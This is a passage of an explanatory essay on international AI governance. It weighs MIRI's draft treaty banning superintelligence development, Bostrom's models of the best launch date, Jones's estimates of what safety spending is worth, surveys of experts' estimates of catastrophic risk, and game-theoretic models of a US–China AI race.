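The ban would thus begin at a tenth of the training compute at which European law presumes a serious risk. This threshold is also lower than the compute used to train some existing models, such as the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using older models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

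To enforce these limits, states would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared and monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the level at which the ban applies. The American export rule sets a much higher limit of 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s.

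The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research into more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea", but note that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. Without a ban on research, regulators would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumers' computers. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal, and the coalition could exempt activities such as self-driving cars from the training limits.

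Inspectors would work continuously at declared sites. A state that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, which the accused state would have to allow within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the coalition's executive council would first have to approve the request unanimously, and its only initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft partly compensates by relying on each country's spies and offering asylum to whistleblowers.

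If diplomacy and sanctions failed, treaty members could sabotage or bomb a project, even in a country that had never signed. The threat of sabotage therefore exists under the treaty as well as in the baseline. The treaty would add conditions, such as a public statement of the target and the terms for stopping, but members would also promise not to retaliate. That promise could make a justified strike less likely to start a war, but it could also make an unjustified strike easier to launch. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large AI clusters.

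The drafters suggest that states build up to the full agreement in stages. The United States and China would first make joint declarations and share information, then open secure channels and notify each other of large training runs, and later negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The incident channel announced in September 2026 would fit the early stages. Once the agreement took effect, inspectors would start with the largest data centres on the first day and reach clusters of 100 chips after about 100 days. The drafters expect that reaching the smallest covered clusters would take until the second year, although the treaty text gives states only 120 days to find them all.

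Scher and colleagues also concede that under their treaty the world would lose useful AI and the United States would lose its lead. They admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they see a greater threat of tyranny in a race that might leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. This comparison is persuasive only if so few people would control superintelligence without the treaty. Anyone who expects several competitors to keep pace with each other, or progress to stall, will give more weight to the treaty's own risk of tyranny.

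A version adopted now would probably have to be stricter than the one the drafters wrote. At the rate of progress they cite, a model trained at the 10²⁴ limit in 2026 would match one that needed about three times as much computing in 2025. They also judged, in August 2025, that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence. If AI now contributes substantially to building its successors, as Amodei believes, inspectors would have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them, and the drafters expected monitoring use to be more invasive.

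### How a pause can backfire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom calculates the best launch date as if someone could choose it. He then warns that nobody can, and lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

Several dangers of governance come from restrictions that are badly timed or badly written. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. Badly written rules can divert effort into paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the danger.

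Development may also move underground, or to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security would push it towards the military, with more secrecy and a greater risk that leaders use AI to seize power. Some states may cheat on an international agreement, and accusations of cheating could themselves start a conflict.

The campaign for a pause could do harm even if no pause follows. It might alert governments to AI's strategic value and intensify their rivalry. Some campaigners might turn violent, and the subject could become too polarised for careful policy. AI companies might unite against their critics and give safety researchers less influence. If governments ignore the warnings and nothing terrible happens, they may also ignore later ones.

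Even a pause that stays in force has drawbacks. It could cause a recession and make people see politics as a fight over a shrinking pool of wealth. It would prolong the dangers from existing AI that better systems might have reduced, and progress in chips and algorithms could create an overhang. Those enforcing the pause might acquire totalitarian powers. A short halt could also become permanent, because those in charge may find a reason to wait each time the launch date arrives. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

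These harms can't all be added together, because some exclude others. A pause that sends development abroad, for example, has not permanently ended it. The harms of campaigning also belong largely to the baseline, since people are already campaigning and will continue whether or not governments sign a treaty. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the items on his list, and he acknowledges that a failed campaign might still bring more money for safety research. Treaty designers can use the list to identify what they should guard against, but the list alone is not enough to determine whether a treaty is worse than a race.

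### Who does the pausing

The likely harms of a pause depend on who imposes it. Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to work on safety. This needs no new regulator and carries little risk of becoming permanent, because it ends when a competitor catches up. For the same reason, it may be too short to help. He thinks it is unclear who leads now, and that any lead is a few months.

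A national moratorium could last longer, but it brings more bureaucracy and a greater risk of military projects and seizures of power. Bostrom thinks it would be more likely to outlast its purpose if it grew out of a popular movement against AI than if officials adopted it for practical reasons. Rivals abroad would be free to continue, and Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause.

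An international prohibition could prevent this. It would also reduce the risk of militarisation if it covered military projects and inspectors could check them. But it would make a permanent ban more likely, because development could not continue anywhere else. MIRI's draft, for example, has no end date, and its council can amend it only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force after the other thought superintelligence safe. MIRI presents this as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules.

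Enforcement presents a similar dilemma, because tight global enforcement could lead towards tyranny, while loose enforcement would leave development to cheats and to states that refused to join. Bostrom therefore sees some promise in a smaller agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. This agreement would be in less danger of becoming permanent, but other countries and smaller projects could carry on developing AI.

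### Good, middling and bad versions

The table below compares the baseline with three regimes that states could plausibly attempt. The outcomes it lists are illustrative judgements. Any of the four arrangements could work, partly work or fail, so a fair comparison should include the chance of each result for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | If it works | If it half works | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
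| Baseline: chip controls, national laws and threats of sabotage | Regulators catch dangerous models, and fear of sabotage deters reckless projects | Chips leak and companies skip some tests, but people contain the accidents | A developer loses control of a system, or a state attacks a rival by mistake |
| Incident channel and shared tests | Early warnings keep an accident from spreading or looking like an attack | Governments share some test results but report incidents late | Nobody answers in a crisis, and governments have neglected other precautions |
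| Fixed-term US-China pause on large training runs | Researchers fix urgent safety problems, and training resumes on time | The largest sites stop, but smaller or hidden projects continue | Cheating or a false accusation restarts the race with less trust |
| Prohibition on the MIRI model | Nobody builds superintelligence until people can do so safely | Progress slows, but secret research continues and useful AI comes late | A covert project overtakes the honest states, or the enforcers become tyrants |

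If the incident channel fails, the world is roughly back at the baseline, with some false confidence added. A failed prohibition could leave the world worse off than the baseline, because honest states would have given up their lead and perhaps built a surveillance system. But a working prohibition is the only one of the four alternatives that directly stops anyone from building superintelligence. How much risk of failure a person should accept for that benefit depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence would be.

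## What do cost-benefit calculations for the whole world say?

A cost-benefit calculation puts numbers on the gains and losses from a choice and compares them. A calculation for the whole world counts everyone's gains and losses, so a choice that benefits one government can still be a net loss. Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have both made such calculations about advanced AI. Bostrom asks how long people should wait for superintelligence to become safer, and Jones asks how much they should spend to make it safer. Neither calculation includes an estimate of the danger from the regime that might enforce the waiting or the spending, so a decision about a treaty needs to add one.

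### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. Unlike someone who declines to play Russian roulette, a patient who declines the surgery still dies. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks an aligned superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

His simplest model allows only two choices, to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. It has four steps:

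1. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. Global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30, and Bostrom rounds the difference.
2. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that constant rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.
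3. The launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once. The expected remaining life after a launch is therefore (1 − x) × 1,400 years.
4. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means that x must be below about 97 per cent.

The general rule is that launching is better for people alive today if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m is the yearly risk of death and q is the quality of life. The subscript 0 means before superintelligence, and 1 means after a successful launch. In the example, m₀ is 1/40, m₁ is 1/1,400 and quality stays the same, so the limit is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 per cent. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent.

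Most of this tolerance for risk comes from the 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people have 60 left instead of 40. The limit is then 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 per cent. If superintelligence added four years, the same formula would give a limit of 9 per cent. Two people who agree on how dangerous superintelligence is can therefore disagree about launching it because they expect medicine to add different numbers of years.

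### Waiting for safety

Few proposals offer a choice only between launching now and never launching. A fixed-term pause, for example, postpones a launch so that researchers can make it safer. Bostrom models such a delay by assuming that the risk falls by a constant proportion each year while people continue to die at the ordinary rate. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the added safety is worth more than the lives lost in the meantime.

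The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ), where λ is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, λ is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19 per cent, so someone who starts with a 20 per cent risk would wait about 8 months. The table gives the waits for other starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch threshold | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
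|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 0.1% | 93% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | About 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

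(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has about 31, but his formula gives the longer wait, so the shorter figure looks like a misprint.)

Long delays are worthwhile only when the starting risk is very high and safety progress is neither fast nor negligible. If progress is fast, the work is soon finished, and if it is negligible, people die while waiting for very little improvement. On this model, supporters of a long moratorium therefore need to believe both that AI is very dangerous and that safety research will make slow but steady progress during the moratorium.

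Bostrom makes waiting look more harmful than it is by converting an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. The actual rate is roughly 0.76 per cent, since 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year in a world of 8.2 billion people. It is lower because much of the population is young and most deaths come later in life. At the lower rate, the formula implies that a person facing a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year should wait about 11 years instead of 8 months. That is somewhat too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the right answer is still years rather than months.

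Other assumptions matter most when safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch at once. If people value each future year of life 3 per cent less than the year before, the best wait is 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, the best choice is again to launch at once. And if they are reluctant to gamble the years they already have for a chance of many more, the best wait is 4.4 years. When the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the same four sets of assumptions all give waits of between 7 and 11 years.

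### Pausing late instead of early

Safety research may go faster once researchers can study the dangerous system directly. Bostrom therefore distinguishes a first phase, before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is available, from a second, in which developers have it but have not yet deployed it widely. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though Bostrom does not separate it sharply from superintelligence.

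In a typical scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for the next year, then more slowly as researchers run out of easy improvements. The best pause after AGI arrives is about 9 months if the starting risk is 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent, and 2.2 years if it is 80 per cent.

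Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up the first phase as well. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best plan in this scenario is to reach AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei similarly argues for slowing down now rather than in 2023 because today's models are worth studying.

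A regime like MIRI's draft agreement would do nearly the opposite, because it would stop developers well before they reached AGI. But a late pause may also need such a regime. A developer who has AGI and expects a rival to have it within months can't safely wait 1.3 years unless the rival also waits. Bostrom's numbers are therefore a better argument against stopping early than against building the means to stop later.

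Safety tests are another reason not to fix a launch date in advance. Bostrom models tests that can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. In one scenario, these tests lower the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent and lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years. In another, they shorten the pause by about two years because developers can launch once the system passes. The tests improve the expected result in every scenario he tries, provided the people in charge act on them.

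### Existing people and future generations

All these models take a person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. From this standpoint, extinction is the early death of about 8 billion people. An impersonal standpoint also counts the people who might live in the future, so the loss includes every later generation. Lowering the probability of extinction can then matter far more than the lives lost while waiting.

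Bostrom made this impersonal argument himself for many years. In 2013, as Olle Häggström recalls in *Full speed ahead!*, Bostrom wrote that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. In his 2026 paper, he left the impersonal analysis for future work.

A simple impersonal model compares AI with everything else that might end humanity. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if AI is more dangerous than the other threats combined, and to raise it otherwise. Delay can raise the risk because an aligned superintelligence could protect people from engineered diseases and other new weapons. In a 2021 model by D. Binder, which Bostrom summarises, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would increase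 the chance of survival by no more than another year of exposure to the other threats would reduce it.

The choice of standpoint can change the answer more than any of Bostrom's refinements. Suppose again that the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, and that other threats have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year (an invented figure). Binder's rule gives a wait of about 29 years, which brings the risk from AI below 1 per cent. Bostrom's person-affecting formula gives a wait of 8 months, when the risk from AI is still 19 per cent.

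Most people probably hold neither view in its pure form. If the risk of extinction starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the best time to launch in Bostrom's basic model is after about 9 years, when the risk is 32 per cent. People willing to make the fairly small sacrifice of a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations could wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to 16 per cent.

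Existing people also have different interests. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and that many of them would not live to see a safer one. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore mean launching earlier. Healthy young people in rich countries would do better with a longer delay.

### Objections to Bostrom's models

Häggström's complaint about future generations is partly about Bostrom's choice of subject. In *Full speed ahead!* he calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as merely the results of the standpoint he was examining. Häggström fears that politicians will take the results literally.

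Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He expects that ordinary people, if asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would reject the offer as absurd rather than answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. This is his guess, not a survey result. Bostrom considers people's concern for others but thinks its effects roughly cancel out, because grandparents who want a safe future for their grandchildren favour waiting, and grandchildren who want to save their grandparents favour haste. This argument covers only people alive now, so it leaves out the concern some people have for whether humanity continues.

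Another critic turned the 97 per cent figure into a choice between two deals:

- Everyone faces a 97 per cent chance of death together, and if they survive, they all live another 1,400 years.
- Superintelligence certainly kills 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and the other 3 per cent live another 1,400 years.

Under Bostrom's simplest model, both deals are worth taking, because either would give the average person an expected 42 more years of life, slightly more than the 40 they can expect now. Although most people would call the second deal monstrous, anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the survivors of the second could have children and rebuild, while the first would probably leave nobody.

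Bostrom replied that his model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technological progress continue. The critic answered that the same swap works at the lower risks in Bostrom's more elaborate models. Bostrom's reply does not change his arithmetic, but life expectancy cannot settle whether to launch if it matters how people die and whether anyone survives.

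The models also include only two outcomes of a launch, death for everyone or a long life for everyone. Several readers objected that a successful launch might benefit only the people who control the system, or let them dominate everyone else permanently. Such an outcome could be worse than an early death, and adding it to the models would lower the risk that existing people should accept.

Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", because nobody controls the launch date and a clumsy pause could backfire. A government would therefore need to know what a treaty would do in practice before rejecting it, even if the relevant cells in his tables are marked "no wait".

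### The value of safety in money

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, starts from what governments already spend to prevent deaths. US federal agencies generally value a statistical life at $10 million when they set health and safety rules, according to Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school. This value reflects what people would pay to reduce their risk of death, not the worth of a particular person's life. If 100 people would each pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

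On this basis, removing a 1 per cent risk that AI kills everyone is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual American output per head of about $86,000. Jones also estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to slow COVID-19, which killed around 0.3 per cent of those it infected. He therefore thinks people would pay much more to prevent an AI disaster that could kill everyone.

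Jones's models suggest that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of its output, more than $310 billion a year, on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. In some scenarios the best amount is above 20 per cent. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, its timing and how well spending reduces it. The best amount averaged slightly more than 8 per cent of output, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending did nothing to lower it.

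The result therefore depends heavily on whether spending can make AI safer. One per cent of output is about $860 per person. At $10 million a life, spending that much is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.0086 percentage points, or less than one in 10,000. But if nobody knows how to turn money into safer AI, even a very large danger does not justify the spending. Governments should also not treat the 8 per cent average as a budget, because each has to choose one amount without knowing which of the simulated worlds it is in.

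Jones's earlier papers, as Bostrom summarises them, deal with growth. In 2016, Jones argued that richer societies should care more about safety, because another dollar of consumption matters less to them while another year of life remains valuable. It can then make sense to slow growth or direct invention towards saving lives. In 2024, Jones asked how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The answer depended heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. The planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, the same medical promise behind Bostrom's results. Since the yearly risk in that model is constant, the planner can limit the total risk only by stopping the AI sooner, not by funding safety research.

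Jones's and Bostrom's conclusions are compatible, because a government could spend heavily on safety and still launch AI fairly soon. Jones has suggested paying for safety research with a tax on the processors that run AI. An international version of this tax might delay AI's benefits much less than a moratorium would. He has also imagined international agreements and institutions like those for nuclear weapons, though he doubts they could work if billions of people had access to dangerous AI.

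### Adding the danger of the regime

Launching later and spending more both look better on paper if no one has to enforce them. The inequality below adds the danger of enforcement. It is an illustration, not a published result. An agreement is worth having if

p × f > t × k + d

- p is the probability of catastrophe without the agreement.
- f is the share of that probability the agreement removes, after allowing for the chance that it fails.
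- t is the probability that the agreement causes lasting harm, such as a tyranny or a prohibition that never ends.
- k is how bad that harm would be compared with the catastrophe, where 1 means equally bad.
- d is the cost of delay, also measured as a fraction of the catastrophe.

This is the earlier comparison between r × D and H, with the catastrophe as the unit of harm.

Suppose that an agreement has an even chance of working. If it works, it removes 70 per cent of the risk, and if it fails, it increases the risk by 10 per cent because honest states have fallen behind. Then f is 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.3. If t is 0.02, k is 0.5 and d is 0.005, the right side is 0.015. Dividing that by 0.3 gives a break-even p of 5 per cent, so the agreement is worth supporting only if the risk of catastrophe is higher than that.

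Changing one input at a time moves the break-even point a long way.

| Input changed | Favourable value | Break-even p | Unfavourable value | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f (share of risk removed) | 0.6 | 2.5% | 0.1 | 15% |
| t (chance of lasting harm) | 0.005 | 2.5% | 0.1 | 18.3% |
| k (weight of that harm) | 0.1 | 2.3% | 1 | 8.3% |
| d (cost of delay) | 0.001 | 3.7% | 0.05 | 20% |

The break-even p is 0.25 per cent if all four values are favourable and 150 per cent if all four are unfavourable. In the unfavourable case, the agreement would do more harm than good even if catastrophe were certain without it. The same is true of any agreement that would make f negative by leaving its honest members less safe.

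Bostrom's models suggest how large d might be. If superintelligence would greatly extend everyone's life, then the 0.76 per cent of people who die during each year of delay lose those extra years. A d of 0.005 corresponds to a delay of about 8 months. A ten-year delay would make d about 0.07 and raise the break-even p to about 27 per cent. From an impersonal standpoint, ten years hardly matter compared with the whole human future, so d is close to zero and the break-even p is about 3 per cent. The size of k also depends on a person's values, especially how bad they think tyranny is compared with extinction.

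The value of t should include only the extra risk of tyranny that the agreement causes. If Scher and colleagues are right that a race poses the greater risk of tyranny, an agreement could lower the overall risk, making t negative. Someone who thinks global monitoring of computers is the main route to tyranny would choose a high t for the same agreement.

An agreement can pass this test without being the best one available. An incident channel might have an f of 0.01, a t of 0.0001, a k of 0.5 and no delay, which gives a break-even p of 0.5 per cent. At a p of 5 per cent, the channel does slightly more good than the stricter agreement in the first example, which only breaks even, but at 10 per cent the stricter agreement does about 16 times as much good as the channel.

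### Where estimates of catastrophe come from

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it questioned 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

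AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey, adds that across three versions of the question 51 per cent of the researchers gave at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. If they accepted the other inputs in the first example, more than half should therefore favour the agreement, but at most about a quarter should if the agreement brought a ten-year delay.

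Only 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts invited to its survey replied, and the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less. The answers also predate the AI incidents of 2026. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts defends its methods against what it considers common misunderstandings. But the wording of a question can change the results a great deal. The same respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation.

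The choice of respondents also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard University event on AI risk gave a mean answer of 50.5 per cent to a similar question before the event. People who chose to attend were probably more worried than most. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet put its own question to 50 Nordic researchers and experts. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors gave probabilities of 60 to 80 per cent, others thought the risk low, and a third group thought too little was known to estimate it.

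Other surveys cover much smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert in mid-2026 gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 70 per cent. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts in a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10 per cent chance of over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years without more safeguards. None of these figures can be used as p if the catastrophe is extinction, because a cyberattack that killed nobody could still cause $100 billion in damage.

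Even the extinction surveys do not measure p exactly, because respondents predict what will happen rather than what would happen without an agreement. A researcher who expects governments to sign a strong treaty in time might give a low probability even if they think having no agreement would be very dangerous. A survey about the treaty would need to collect both numbers. Support for a slowdown does not reveal a probability either. More than half the researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but people can favour that for many reasons.

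Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. There is no record of past extinctions by AI and no accepted theory that predicts one, so the numbers are only opinions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01 per cent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton said in a September 2026 interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it" and called a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade not unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

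*The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that no objective probability exists but argues that experts' judgements should still inform decisions. A government that refuses to give a number still makes a judgement about the risk. If it accepts the other inputs but rejects an agreement with a break-even p of 5 per cent, it is acting as though the risk were below 5 per cent. It only needs to decide whether the risk is above or below that threshold, so it does not have to choose between estimates of 12 and 17 per cent.

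This reply works best for mild measures, because nearly every estimate in the surveys is above the break-even point for an incident channel. It works less well for a long moratorium, whose break-even point falls in the middle of the range where experts disagree. It also doesn't make the other inputs more reliable. There is no record of AI treaties from which to estimate f or t, so anyone who rejects guesses about extinction should be just as sceptical of confident claims that a treaty would fail or end in tyranny.

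## Is restraint in a state's own interest?

Governments decide whether to sign a treaty based on their own country's interests, so they may reject one that would leave every country better off. A state that stops developing AI bears the full disadvantage of falling behind, while the added safety benefits everyone, including rivals that never stopped. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected on these grounds to the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, saying that it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats this reasoning as the prevailing view and uses game theory to argue that it can be wrong.

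### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to hold back or race. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is State A's payoff, the second is State B's, and higher is better. The numbers are invented.

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

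| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both held back. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each state would gain by breaking it.

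The second table is a trust game, also called an assurance game or stag hunt:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does best by doing whatever B does. If both hold back or both race, neither state can gain by changing its choice alone, so both outcomes are stable. Both prefer to hold back together, but either will race if it expects the other to.

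The only difference between the tables is whether a state that races alone does better than it would if both held back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, works out when it would. Suppose a state that builds superintelligence alone either wins or causes a catastrophe that destroys everyone. The game becomes a trust game when the risk of catastrophe exceeds

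gain from winning / (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe)

If a state's rival is holding back, the state is better off holding back too when the risk of catastrophe from racing is high enough. That risk has to be above 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, but only above 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad. The harm from losing the race does not affect this threshold, because a state can't lose to a rival that isn't racing. Fear of losing still matters if the state doubts that its rival will hold back.

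### When a pause pays for both sides

Roussel and colleagues add the strength of the two competitors to this picture. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and four quantities determine the best choice:

- Δ is the capability gap, or how far the leader is ahead. At parity it is 0.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so if W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
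- C is the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence. Both states get −C if it happens, whoever built it.
- σ is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead helps.

The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winning state raced and zero if it paused. When both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival that pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ is 0.1.

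Take two equal states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning. If one races alone, its chance rises to 82 per cent. The formulas in the paper's appendix then give each state these expected payoffs:

| C | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Trust game |
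| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Both pause |

When C is 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. When C is above about 1.6, a state does worse by racing alone than by pausing together with its rival, so the states are in a trust game. When C is above about 8.9, a state should pause even if its rival races, because it still has an 18 per cent chance of winning safely.

In the trust game, the greater the danger (C), the less a state needs to trust its rival before pausing. When C is 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to pause too. When C is 5, a 20 per cent likelihood is enough.

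The fourth outcome, in which only the laggard races, occurs only when one state has a clear lead. If Δ is 0.2 and the other values stay the same, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause. Suppose C is 2. By racing alone, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. Even then, the leader does better by pausing (0.51) than by racing too (0.45), because it will probably win anyway and prefers to win safely. Both states race if C is below 1.35, only the laggard races if C is between 1.35 and 3.56, and both pause if C is higher.

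A clear lead therefore makes a pause harder to start but easier to keep. Equal states can sustain a pause once C reaches 1.6, but only if they trust each other. With a clear leader, C has to reach 3.6, but then the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard's best response is to pause too. We can't use the model to convert a lead in months into a value of Δ, so we can't tell which case is closer to the United States and China today.

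The other two quantities move the boundaries as well. For equal states, they are:

| W | σ | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI, wins" amounts to a belief that the winner takes nearly all the benefits (W is close to 1). A government that expected the loser to get a larger share would have less reason to race. More uncertainty also favours a pause, because cutting corners then improves the odds of winning by less.

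### How far to trust that result

Roussel and colleagues assumed the 15 per cent risk with surveys of AI researchers in mind. The median answer in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 5 per cent. If racing carried that risk, equal states would both race until C reached 2.9, even though the model assumes that taking less risk also gains less speed.

The model's "pause" also leaves states better off than a real moratorium would, because a state that pauses can still win. The two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas it affects only which state builds it. When both states pause, one of them eventually wins safely, which is closer to careful development than to a ban.

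Suppose instead that a moratorium stops both states, that each values its present position at 0.5 (halfway between total defeat and victory), and that a state which breaks the moratorium always wins. Breaking it is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so the moratorium can hold only if C is above 2.3 instead of 1.6. C would have to be higher still to deter a government that valued its present position less.

Two of the seven authors, Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk, belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the kind of moratorium the paper defends. Their affiliation matters mainly for the choice of assumptions, such as that a pause carries no risk, since anyone can check the formulas. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

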